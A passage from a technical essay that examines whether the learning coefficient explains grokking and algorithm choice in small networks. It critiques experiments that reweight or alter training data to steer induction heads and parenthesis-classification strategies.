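The weight aᵢ belongs to a feature found only in example i, while u and v are two successive weights on a feature that all examples share. For a new example, the model predicts uv, and the correct answer is also 1. Training starts from aᵢ = 0 and u = v = 0.00001 and uses gradient descent with tiny steps on half the summed squared error.

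The aᵢ can grow immediately, but u and v grow more slowly because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. By the time the model fits the training data, every aᵢ is about 0.97 and uv is only 0.03. Weight decay then favors a larger uv, because the sum of squared weights is about 9.5 at this first solution but only 1.9 at aᵢ = 0.1 and uv = 0.9. If the penalty is 0.0005 times the sum, the model fits its training data within a few units of time, but its prediction for new examples takes nearly 1,000 units to pass 0.5.

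The learning coefficient of the training loss is 5 at every solution of this model, because each aᵢ can correct the error on its own example whatever u and v are. Late generalisation therefore doesn't require solutions with different learning coefficients. In this model, the size of the weights determines which solution training reaches, and the small starting values of u and v explain why generalisation comes late.

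The size of the weights is therefore an important rival explanation to λ̂ in real experiments on grokking. Cullen and colleagues also used weight decay, and they cite earlier work that links grokking to the norm of the weights, but their main plots compare λ̂ only with the Hessian trace. Comparing λ̂ with the norm, and doing runs with the norm held fixed, would show whether λ̂ adds information beyond the norm.

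### Choosing an algorithm by changing the data

Wang and Murfet come closest to intervening on λ. They calculate which training examples would make one solution more degenerate relative to another, change the dataset accordingly and retrain. To do this they use the susceptibility, which measures how much a posterior average, such as the one in the LLC estimator, changes if one example gets slightly more weight. They estimate it from SGLD samples, using the covariance between the loss on that example and the loss on the whole dataset.

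In one experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control the induction heads of a language model with the same architecture as Hoogland and colleagues'. They used the susceptibilities of individual attention heads to identify the tokens most closely connected with repeated phrases, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each weighting. A factor of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A factor of 4 made them form earlier and often produced three of them, compared with one or sometimes two in the ordinary models. Almost any theory of learning would predict this, since the network got less or more training on the pattern that induction heads exploit.

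The other experiment examined which of two algorithms a network learns. Small transformers classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The 200,000 training strings were either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The test used strings missing from the training data, such as ")(", which have equal counts but the wrong order. A network that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 1, while one that only counts scores 0.

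Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in three existing models near each extreme. Strings that were correct except for two extra closing parentheses raised λ̂ most for nesting relative to counting. For the opposite effect, they chose strings whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two and in which closing parentheses were ahead at least as often as opening ones. They generated thousands of strings of each kind, used them to replace some of the incorrect training strings, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. They also checked how the new data changed λ̂ in 15 existing models.

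| Training data | Change in λ̂ | Mean score of the new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

As planned, the "almost nested" strings made nesting more complex by this measure, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise λ̂ for counting but lowered it for both algorithms. The relative change still favoured nesting, and so did the result. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction for λ̂ failed because the change to the data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

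Susceptibilities predicted the direction of both shifts before training, and none of the other studies included such a prediction. It is harder to say whether λ caused the shifts, because new data change the gradients and the whole loss surface along with λ. There is also a simple explanation that doesn't involve λ, which is that adding more than 36,000 "almost nested" strings gives the network direct practice in accurate counting. Each string looks correct until its last two symbols, and a network can reject it by detecting that the counts differ by two.

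The only control was the original dataset. A better control would add equally rare strings in the same numbers, chosen so that they do not change the difference in λ̂. Choosing strings by a rival measure, such as their effect on sharpness, would also give a useful comparison. The 100 networks per dataset came from ten random seeds combined with ten orderings of the data, so they are not 100 independent trials. This matters little for the fall to 0.004 but makes the rise from 0.310 to 0.497 less certain.

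The shifts also look too small for the networks to be draws from a Bayesian posterior. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ should give odds of about 200,000 to 1, leaving constants aside. If we treat every network as using one algorithm or the other, the original data gave odds of about 31 to 69 for nesting, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.07. The rise to nearly even odds would require a change in that difference of about the same size. SGD therefore responds to λ far more weakly than a Bayesian learner would, unless the two algorithms' coefficients happen to be almost equal or the constants almost cancel the difference.
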